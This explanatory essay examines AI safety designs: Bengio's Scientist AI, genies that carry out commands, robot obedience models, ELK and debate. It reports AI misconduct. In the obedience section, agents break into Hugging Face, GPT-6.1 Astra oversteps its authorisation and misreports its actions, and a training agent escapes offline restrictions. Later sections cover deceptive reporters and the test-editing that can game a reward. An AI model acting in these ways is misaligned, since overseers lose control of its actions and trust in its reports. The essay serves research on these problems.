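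Web search is a form of inquiry, and these models score between 7 and 13 percentage points lower without it. Newer models may soon make up this loss, since Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools scored almost as high as Gemini 3 Pro had scored with them three months earlier. But the exam's questions have settled answers, so it understates how much inquiry matters for questions such as the one about tonight's train. It may also overstate the benefit of search, because models can sometimes find the exam's answers online.

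These comparisons cannot show that a machine needs preferences about the world. Each pair of scores comes from a single trained model, and only its time to think or access to information changes, so any preferences it has are the same for both scores. To test whether preferences help, researchers would have to train two models on the same material, reward only one for its effects on the world, and compare their answers.

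Rewarding models for correct answers doesn't settle the question either. Developers train much of a model's skill at extended reasoning by rewarding it for correct answers to math problems, and nothing the model does can change which answers are correct. But a reward for pleasing a user depends on how the user reacts, and a reward for passing a software test can depend on what the model does to the test, if the model can edit it.

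### A predictor without a stake in the outcome

Bengio's Scientist AI is the most detailed attempt to design a machine that can search and inquire but has no preferences. The 2025 paper proposed it, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) set out the mathematics. Earlier work on Oracles was mostly about how to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas Scientist AI is meant to be trained so that it never develops preferences. An overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describes the aim as increasing a system's intelligence while limiting its goal-directedness and its means of acting.

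Language models learn to continue text that is full of people who want things. The Scientist AI would instead learn from statements that carry one of two labels. A factual statement records a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven theorem. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the data would contain the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, but not the claim itself.

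The Predictor, a neural network, then learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad range of possible explanations and giving more weight to those that fit the data better. In symbols, the target for a statement y in a context x is

P(y | x, D),

where D is the fixed set of training data. The starting weights, called the prior, favour simpler explanations.

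Since most of the data record what people said, the Predictor might learn only to predict what people say. The design includes a second model, the Explainer, which is meant to prevent this by proposing unstated facts that could account for the records. If the data include a claim, one of the explanations it proposes must be that the claim is true. When hundreds of laboratories report that a compound melts at 80°C, the simplest explanation is usually that it does. A user can then ask for the probability that something is true, rather than for what a person would say about it.

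The Explainer also helps with hard questions. Suppose someone asks whether the last train to Leeds will run, and the Explainer suggests that a strike might matter. The Predictor puts the chance of a strike at 20%, the chance that the train runs during a strike at 5%, and the chance that it runs otherwise at 95%. The chance that the train runs is then

0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.77.

If the Predictor's direct estimate was 90%, its probabilities contradict each other, and training penalises the contradiction. *Latent Coherence* (2026) sets out to test whether today's leading language models are consistent in this way without such training. It cites earlier findings that language models violate simpler rules of probability.

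The last part is the scaffold around the Predictor. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, explains that this separate code, which people can audit, would do the searching and use the tools. Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and if nothing does. If releasing the answer raises the risk too much, the scaffold withholds it.

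The complete system therefore does have a preference, since it avoids a particular harm. People write that preference into the scaffold, where others can inspect it. The same applies to self-fulfilling forecasts, such as the one for the bank whose risk of failure would be either 2% or 92%, depending on which figure was published. The Predictor would report that both figures would be accurate if published, and the scaffold would choose between them by an explicit rule.

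### Training that ignores the effects of answers

An accurate predictor could still steer events. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. A machine publishes the chance that the number will move up, and any published figure between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. If the machine always announced 75% when the number was below 10 and 25% when it was above, it would push the number towards 10. Its forecasts would still be perfectly accurate, so a score based on their accuracy after publication would not penalise it.

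The design's main safeguard is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns only from data collected before training began, and the developers choose between versions only by how well they fit those data. The Predictor may learn to forecast the consequences of an answer, including its own, but no version scores better because its answers brought about an outcome someone wanted. Later records of what happened after the machine gave its answers can enter the data for a future training run in the same form as any other observation.

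Bengio and colleagues express part of this as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the prior and the past, swapping them should not change how training proceeds. A Predictor that also has this symmetry cannot push the number in the example towards 10, because it would have to push equally hard towards −10. But it can still push the number towards 0, because swapping positive and negative numbers leaves 0 unchanged. They acknowledge this exception, and have not yet worked out exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding effects.

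The rule also applies to the developer. If a company trained ten Predictors, sold them all and kept the one customers liked best, it would be selecting for effects on customers, even if the training code didn't reward those effects.

### What the safety theorem bounds

Training might still produce a Predictor that steers even after the reward for steering is removed, so the central theorem is about the probability of getting a dangerous one. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers.

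The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in a band have almost the same training score. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can make dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common within a band, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. This follows because the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most C × R, so the overall share is too. The argument therefore depends on whether C and R are small.

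Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot could harm 100 users only by wrongly approving 100 replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They expect C to be small because no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors.

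They offer the calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the example's most optimistic assumption is that the mistakes are independent. A single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000. They would presumably answer that such a belief conflicts with the data and worsens the training score. This would help if the data contained enough about flattery and training gave those questions enough weight. The design requires that weighting, but no theorem can guarantee that the data contains enough about flattery.

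Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Tests could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but they could not show that R is small. Random networks are also almost never good predictors, so we would learn little about the bands that matter most by drawing networks at random.

### What is still missing

The theorem measures harm by the ideal posterior rather than by what would happen, so even a perfect Predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. The argument also assumes that the guardrail would be good enough if the Predictor were perfect, which is not obvious. Suppose the guardrail permits any answer that raises the odds of a harm by no more than a tenth. If the chance of the harm starts at 0.1%, 100 answers that each raise the odds by a tenth will bring it to about 93%. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment would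 need an overall limit as well as a limit for each answer.

They leave out other dangers, including deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, interactions among groups of Predictors, and agents that people build on top of a Predictor. They also admit that the Predictor might contain knowledge that never appears in its stated reasons. Requiring the Explainer to put its reasons into words makes hidden reasoning harder but does not rule it out.

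The argument that the Predictor would be accurate is also unfinished. It applies as data and computing power grow without limit, and doesn't show how accurate a Predictor of a given size would be. The whole design also depends on sorting the world's text into facts and claims, and there is no complete method for doing that yet.

Bengio and colleagues list experimental tests as future work. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system. The case for the design therefore rests mainly on argument so far. The proposed machine would search without any reward for changing the world, which answers Yudkowsky's claim that an Oracle must have goals. But the argument does not establish that such a machine would answer hard questions as well as today's models do.

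Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could take an existing language model, train it further on labelled statements with the new objective, and compare its safety and reasoning with those of other models. If it reasoned about as well as a model the same developers had trained in the usual way, that would be the first direct evidence that strong answers do not depend on rewards for their effects. If it reasoned much worse, the cause might be the missing rewards, the unfamiliar data format or an immature method, and researchers would have to separate these before blaming the lack of goals.

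## What does obeying commands require beyond answering questions?

Bengio's Predictor only estimates probabilities and leaves any action to people or separate code, whereas a genie carries out commands itself. A good answer to the question "How would I free up space on my laptop?" might suggest uninstalling unused programs, moving videos to another drive and deleting old downloads. The owner works through the list, notices a signed lease among the downloads, and keeps it. The answer didn't have to mention the lease, because the owner knew about it. A machine given the command "Free up space on my laptop" would have to work out for itself that the lease should be kept.

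### What the laptop command leaves out

A command to free up disk space sets no limits on what to delete, and deleting everything would free up the most. The owner wants to keep the family photos, the tax records and the operating system, but would never think to say so. The machine has to work out these limits from general knowledge of what people can replace. They can download a film again, but not a video of a child's first steps.

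Deleting a file can also have side effects. If the photo folder syncs with a family account, a picture deleted from the laptop disappears from everyone's phone. An answer could warn about this, so foreseeing side effects is useful for answering questions too. But a person following the answer's instructions may see the first few pictures vanish and stop, whereas a program can delete 9,000 before anyone looks.

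Suppose a machine told to tidy a laptop finds a 40-gigabyte folder called "thesis_old", which may be rubbish or four years' work. The machine should ask about it, but if it asked about every file, the owner would be better off tidying the laptop by hand. Asking, like checking an answer, is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents is greater than the value of the owner's time. If there is a 1% chance that the folder contains something worth $5,000, the average loss from deleting it is $50, far more than the time needed to answer a short question is worth. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the chance to ask questions before and during a task as one reason a genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign, which pursues long-term aims on its own. It adds that the machine has to recognise the ambiguity. In this case, the machine will ask only if it recognises that the folder might be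 valuable.

The laptop's browser may be logged in to an online storage service, where another $10 a month would solve the problem without deleting anything. That might be the best solution, but the owner has not authorised the machine to spend money. Obeying commands therefore requires staying within what the owner authorised as well as avoiding harm, because an unauthorised action may be harmless.

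Commands can also conflict. Suppose a user tells the machine to free up space on a laptop. The user's work folder fills most of the disk, but last month the user said, "Never delete anything in my work folder." A new command usually replaces an old one, but people expect a standing rule like this to survive later commands that don't mention it. If the laptop belongs to an employer who requires staff to keep certain records, the machine also needs to know whose orders take priority.

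Finally, the machine has to stop when the job is done. If the owner needs 12 gigabytes for an update, the job is done once comfortably more than that is free, even if the machine could delete more. Part of Arbital's definition of a task-directed machine is that limited effort and resources are enough to fulfil each order. The machine also has to stop when the owner says so, even if the job is unfinished.

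A sensible teenager who helps a grandparent with a laptop can do all this fairly well, so none of it requires superhuman intelligence. But obeying commands does require broad understanding, and more reliability than answering questions does, because the machine may not be able to undo a mistake.

### A genie that shows its plan first

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests a genie that gives a preview, describing the important effects it expects from a command and asking the user to confirm before it acts. This would work well if the machine planned to delete 30 files, since the user could read the list, but for 9,000 files the machine would have to summarise.

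*Superintelligence 15* points out that such a summary helps only if the machine knows that an effect might bother the user but is unsure whether it would. A machine that does not know the family shares the photo folder might offer to "remove 9,000 photos that are already backed up", and the owner would probably agree. Previews also take people's time, so they have the same competitive disadvantage that Branwen saw in human review.

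Bostrom also thinks a genie should follow the intention behind a command, because a very powerful genie that took its orders literally could kill everyone the first time someone used it. The ideal genie would interpret commands as a good butler does. But a butler who knows his employer well enough can predict the next order, so he has little reason to wait for it. This is why Bostrom sees only a slight difference between a genie and a sovereign.

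He does not think being able to order a genie to stop makes much difference either. A "stop" order works if the genie has merely misunderstood, but the genie will ignore the order if carrying out the original command has become a goal in itself.

Oracles and genies can also stand in for each other. A genie becomes an oracle if people only command it to answer questions. An oracle can replace a genie by giving step-by-step instructions or by writing a genie's program. Bostrom concludes that the two differ mainly in the precautions they allow. People can confine an oracle more easily, and he thinks having a superintelligence carry out a plan instead of giving people a blueprint to inspect saves too little time to justify giving up that protection.

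A programmer can already turn a chatbot that answers questions into a system that carries out commands by asking it for instructions to free up disk space and having a script run whatever it returns. The chatbot still only produces text, but nobody reads the instructions before they run, so nobody can catch an unwanted step.

### The wish and the burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) gives the best-known argument that commands are dangerous. It describes a hypothetical device, the "Outcome Pump", that makes chosen outcomes more likely by resetting time when other outcomes occur. If it resets time after 99% of a coin's heads and 1% of its tails, then 1% of the heads and 99% of the tails remain, so the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

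The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device has no mind and does not understand English, so the user selects her from a photograph and sets the device to favour outcomes where she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

Each new restriction on a wish rules out one bad way to fulfil it, and there are far too many bad ways to list. People overlook this because they never consider the plans they would find appalling. A user who wishes for their mother's rescue also cares about her health, whether the rescue traumatises her, and how it affects other people. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie would be safe only if it judged outcomes by all of the user's standards,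 and the user would then hardly need to make a wish.

Language models seem to have weakened this argument, because they usually understand what a person means by a command in English. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) observes that GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and that it could tell people which outcomes were good or bad nearly as reliably as an average human. Barnett recalls a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) called a scene from *Fantasia* a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks. He thinks GPT-4 is evidence that specifying what people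 value is easier than MIRI had claimed.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky replied that his point was that human values are complicated, which makes it hard to build a machine with the right goals. He said he had never claimed a superintelligence would be unable to understand or predict those values.

Barnett's evidence matters more for a machine of modest ability. Such a machine needs the information that people keep photos and value their mothers' lives, and language models have that information. The Outcome Pump is dangerous partly because it can reach outcomes that no person would think of. Yudkowsky expects stranger results from a more powerful genie, which might throw the mother out of the Solar System. He also separates genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from those for which no wish is safe. His argument is therefore weakest against the kind of machine that its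 supporters say need not be superhuman.

### Understanding an order without following it

Barnett distinguishes two ways someone can fail to do what you intended. Your instructions may not express what you want, or the person may understand them and not want to obey. To tell these apart in a machine, we can ask it whether a laptop's owner would mind it buying online storage without permission, then tell it to free up space on the laptop. If it says the owner would mind but buys storage anyway, teaching it more about what people want won't solve the problem.

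Critics of the reply to Yudkowsky often express this distinction by saying that the genie "knows but doesn't care", after an essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. As Barnett reads the essay, the genie cares too much about the goal its programmers gave it. The programmers have to write that goal before the machine can understand what they meant. By the time it understands, it is already pursuing what they wrote and has no reason to change.

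*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that language models' early training on human writing probably teaches them concepts such as helpfulness and honesty, although a model can have these concepts without being motivated by them. Developers can therefore train a model to be helpful after it has some concept of helpfulness.

But developers can reward only the behaviour they observe. If they see only the free disk space and a favourable report, a model that bought storage without reporting it may score as well as one that did the job properly. A better understanding of what the owner wants could even help a model write a report that hides the purchase.

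### When the person gives the wrong order

Obedience can cause harm when people give bad orders. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Should Robots be Obedient?* and examine the problem mathematically.

In their model, a person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows what they want. Each action has features, such as how much disk space it frees up and how many photos it deletes. The value of an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight for how much the person cares about it. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The person sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that they order action a is proportional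 to

exp(value of a / β),

so they order better actions more often. As β approaches 0 they always order the best action, and as it becomes very large their orders become random.

The robot estimates the weights from the orders it has received. If the owner has carefully kept photos through 50 earlier jobs, an order to delete the whole photo folder may be a mistake. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. They also define its "autonomy advantage" as how much more value, on average, the person gets from the robot's choices than from what they ordered. This advantage is zero for a robot that always obeys.

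"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves, for a simplified case in which each job is independent of the last, that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to obey only when the order is the best available action. The more mistakes people make, the more they eventually gain from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less reliable evidence of it.

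These results depend on the robot's model of what people care about. If the model has no feature for photos, an order to delete programs and keep the photos looks like a mistake, so the robot overrules it. In simulations, robots whose models lacked features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with a correct model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

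Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect missing features. One of their robots chooses the feature weights that best explain the orders so far. Some set of weights will usually explain a single order, so a robot with an adequate model should agree with nearly any first order. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order, treats each as if it were the first, and records how often it would have agreed. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when the model was right.

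The machine's accuracy can depend heavily on its model of the person. Suppose each job has two options, and the person orders the better one 80% of the time. The machine's own estimate of which is better is right 90% of the time if its model of the person is good, but 60% if the model is wrong. Its mistakes are independent of the person's.

With the good model, the machine and the person disagree on 26 jobs in 100. If the machine always follows its own estimate, it corrects the person's mistake in 18 of these and overrules a good order in the other 8. With the wrong model, they disagree on 44 jobs, and the machine corrects 12 mistakes but overrules 32 good orders.

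| What the machine does | Better option chosen, good model | Better option chosen, wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 80% | 80% |
| Always follows its own estimate | 90% | 60% |
| Asks again when it disagrees | 93% | 83% |

As in the simulations, the machine with the wrong model overrules the person more often, and it may be just as confident as the machine with the good one. If the probability that a machine's model is good is q, its own estimate is right 90q + 60(1 − q) percent of the time. For this to be better than obeying, q must be greater than two-thirds. Milli and colleagues likewise conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

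The table's last row assumes that the person's second answer is also right 80% of the time, whatever the first one was. This is generous, because people often repeat their mistakes. If they always did, asking would be no better than obeying. A machine that asks would also question between a quarter and nearly half of all orders.

Insisting on obedience sacrifices less accuracy when the machine is less capable. The owner loses nothing by insisting if the machine is right 60% of the time, but if it is right 99% of the time, insisting lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, to 80%. So as machines improve, their owners have more reason to let them overrule orders. The model doesn't cover machines whose goals differ from their owners', which might disobey to pursue those goals.

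### Do more capable models obey better?

If obedience depended mainly on understanding, more capable models should obey better. Results from 2026 are mixed, and many come from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. A score of zero does not prove that the model always stays within its authorised target, because even 100 runs without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of about 3%.

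The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found the opposite in simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out these attacks without authorisation. Both sets of results may be right, because a model that has learned to respect one kind of boundary may not have learned to respect others.

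On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at completing demanding tasks without human help, but worse than GPT-6 Astra at doing only what it was authorised to do and at telling users truthfully what it had done. The model went ahead with work without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

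Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 had improved on giving up, which OpenAI calls "laziness". If training rewards a model for getting past obstacles, the model may learn to work around a refused permission as it would a crashed program.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model follows users' directions more closely when it makes slides, documents and spreadsheets. The model is also more capable than GPT-6 Astra, beating it by 5.2% on a test called Agents' Last Exam, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

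| What was compared | Earlier model | More capable model | Change in obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% | Better |
| Unauthorised attacks in simulation (AISI) | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Worse |
| Staying in scope and reporting truthfully (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse |
| Following directions in documents (OpenAI) | Previous Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Better |

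GPT-6.1 became more capable and less obedient at the same time, but the first row shows that this does not always happen. The improvement in documents is only weak evidence that a model will stay within the scope of its instructions, because a model can follow a slide template exactly and then email the slides to someone the user never mentioned.

OpenAI has also relied on limits outside the model. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline, a different model from GPT-6.1, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Without that access, an agent cannot reach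 an outside chatbot even if it is not disposed to obey.

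## What use is an answer that no human can check?

After a machine tidies a laptop, the owner can check the work by looking at how much disk space is free. Many answers cannot be checked so directly, and a more able machine can give more answers of this kind. Greater ability therefore does not always make a machine more useful.

### From a glance to no check at all

The table puts answers in order of how people can check them, from the easiest to the hardest.

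| How people can check | Example of an answer | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| At a glance | The word that solves an anagram | A second |
| By a cheap test | The two prime factors of a very large number | One multiplication |
| By formal proof | A theorem with a proof written in Lean | A computer, and someone to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one |
| By waiting | The chance of rain on a given day next month | A month, and many similar forecasts |
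| Not at all | Whether a patient who died would have lived on a different drug | No test exists |

Often a person can easily check one answer to a question but not the opposite answer. Suppose a college wants to fit 300 exams into two weeks so that no student has two at once. If a machine answers that this is possible, it can print the timetable, and a clerk can look for clashes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the general case, in which a machine supplies values that satisfy a set of conditions to prove that they can all hold at once. If the machine answers that no timetable works, it may have no short proof to print.

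Waiting can take too long. The people who order a bridge can't wait 80 years to learn whether it will last 80 years.

New instruments can make an answer easier to check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, which astronomers at first could only infer from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about a degree from its calculated position.

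### Why better machines give harder answers

A machine below expert level mostly answers questions that an expert could have answered. At worst, an expert can check its answer by redoing the work, so checking never takes much more effort than having the expert answer the question.

A superhuman machine can answer those questions too, and more reliably. But it also gives answers that no expert could have produced, so nobody can redo the work. People can check such an answer only if it comes with an easy test or a formal proof, or if later events show whether it was right. Answers in mathematics often come with a test or proof, which is one reason the results of 2026 are so persuasive, but a business strategy usually comes with neither. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many tasks are too loosely described for any automatic test to capture, and that even an expert would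 find it very hard to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can measure how reliable the machine is on questions that no human can check. Suppose a right answer is worth $100 and an unnoticed mistake costs $900, so an unchecked answer is worth having only if the machine is right more than 90% of the time. Experts find that it is right 97% of the time on the questions they can check. On the others it is right only 85% of the time, but nobody can measure this. A user who trusts it everywhere gains an average of $70 per answer on the first group and loses $50 on the second, and may never discover the loss.

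More capable machines can also make checking easier, for example by writing out a proof in Lean or pointing to the one line of a contract that matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models produced work that was harder to criticise but were also better critics.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

People who can't check an answer still form an opinion of it, and a skilled persuader can change that opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or a model that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who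 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they persuaded more.

These debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, a model raised donations to the charity Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

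The models seem to have won by saying more. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners rarely noticed inaccuracy. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

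This is indirect evidence about Oracles, because the researchers had instructed the models to persuade and the policy questions had no agreed right answer. The study therefore doesn't show that a model will argue for a falsehood when someone asks it a plain question. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. Still, the study shows that a reader's confidence in an answer is a poor check on whether it is true. This is a problem for developers too, because they often train models to give answers that people judge to be good.

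### What the vault's camera does not show

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI protects a diamond by operating sensors and machinery too complicated for the vault's owners to control. Part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show next, given its current view and a possible sequence of actions. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

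Some sequences would lose the diamond and still produce a good video, perhaps because a thief leaves a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in its calculations. The owners therefore want to ask it whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and get an answer based on everything it has calculated. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to give such answers.

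The obvious method is to train an extra part, the reporter, to turn the predictor's calculations into answers. The owners train it on simple scenes that they fully understand and hope that it will also answer honestly about complicated ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has calculated about the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

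| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simple, a thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| Complicated, a thief takes it and fools the camera | No | No | Yes |

Only the last scene distinguishes the direct translator from the human simulator, and the owners can't use it for training because they would label it wrongly. Wrong labels in the training data would favor the human simulator. If people label 10,000 scenes and mistake a fake for the real diamond in 100 of them, the direct translator matches 9,900 labels and the human simulator matches all 10,000.

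Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an answer honest if it is the one the machine considers most probable. If evaluators make mistakes that a machine can learn to predict, any machine that earns the highest possible reward will reproduce those mistakes and so be dishonest. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a machine that simulates them. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of them right. It may learn to find faults or to predict which faults the engineer would find, and the two differ only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

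According to the paper, its results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI, so a machine with no preferences about the world may still tell people what they would believe anyway.

The theorem does not show that a human simulator is the likely result. Christiano and colleagues think direct translation might well be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, since the predictor has already done the computation. The theorem also covers only training methods that cannot favour one top-scoring machine over another. Developers who could examine a model's internal calculations might find a way to do so.

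*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to recover facts that models had been trained to use but deny knowing. One model, for example, wrote replies that suited a female user but, when asked, denied knowing that the user was female. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue. Methods that examined the model's internal activity also helped, but less. The researchers could tell which methods worked because they had planted the facts themselves. Someone who used the same methods to learn a fact they didn't already know would have nothing to compare the results with.

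*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another method. During training, the model receives information about how good its evaluator is. In use, it must answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. Training includes no ideal evaluator, so the method works only if the model extrapolates correctly beyond the best evaluator it trained with.

### Two machines and a weaker judge

People might also check hard answers with help from a second machine. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question and that a person then judge which gave the most true and useful information. The systems train against each other, and because only one can win, training rewards each for exposing the other's errors.

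A simple sum shows how this could help a judge who can't do the whole task. Suppose a machine claims that 1,024 numbers add up to a certain total, and an opponent disputes it. The machine has to state the sum of each half of the list. The judge checks that the two sums add up to the claimed total, and the opponent picks the half it considers wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after ten rounds, only one number is left, which the judge looks up in the list. If the total was false, at least one half was false in every round, so a competent opponent will always lead the judge to a misstated number. The judge does 10 additions instead of 1,023.

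Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who examines an answer directly can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a quick check, as the exam timetable does. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. In a small experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Having debaters compete to convince it raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

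No real debater plays perfectly, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the right answer does better on average even if its computing time is limited.

Another difficulty is that an opponent may be unable to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose a machine claims that a 600-digit number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and states that no range contains an actual factor. The opponent may know that the claim is false, but it would have to find a factor to identify the false step, which may be impossible in practice. The paper proposes that the opponent estimate how likely each step is to be true. If one step in 100 is false and neither side can tell which, the opponent can give each a probability of 99%, and the judge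 then has reason to doubt a conclusion that needs all 100.

Recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development was true, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. When a single copy argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve. Groups of judges with weighted votes did best, at 65.3%.

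Debate didn't reliably help when language models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues suggest an explanation. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic, and the critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Nearly all the improvement came from a single criticism, and further rounds added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, because a critic can't help a judge that doesn't examine the problems it points out.

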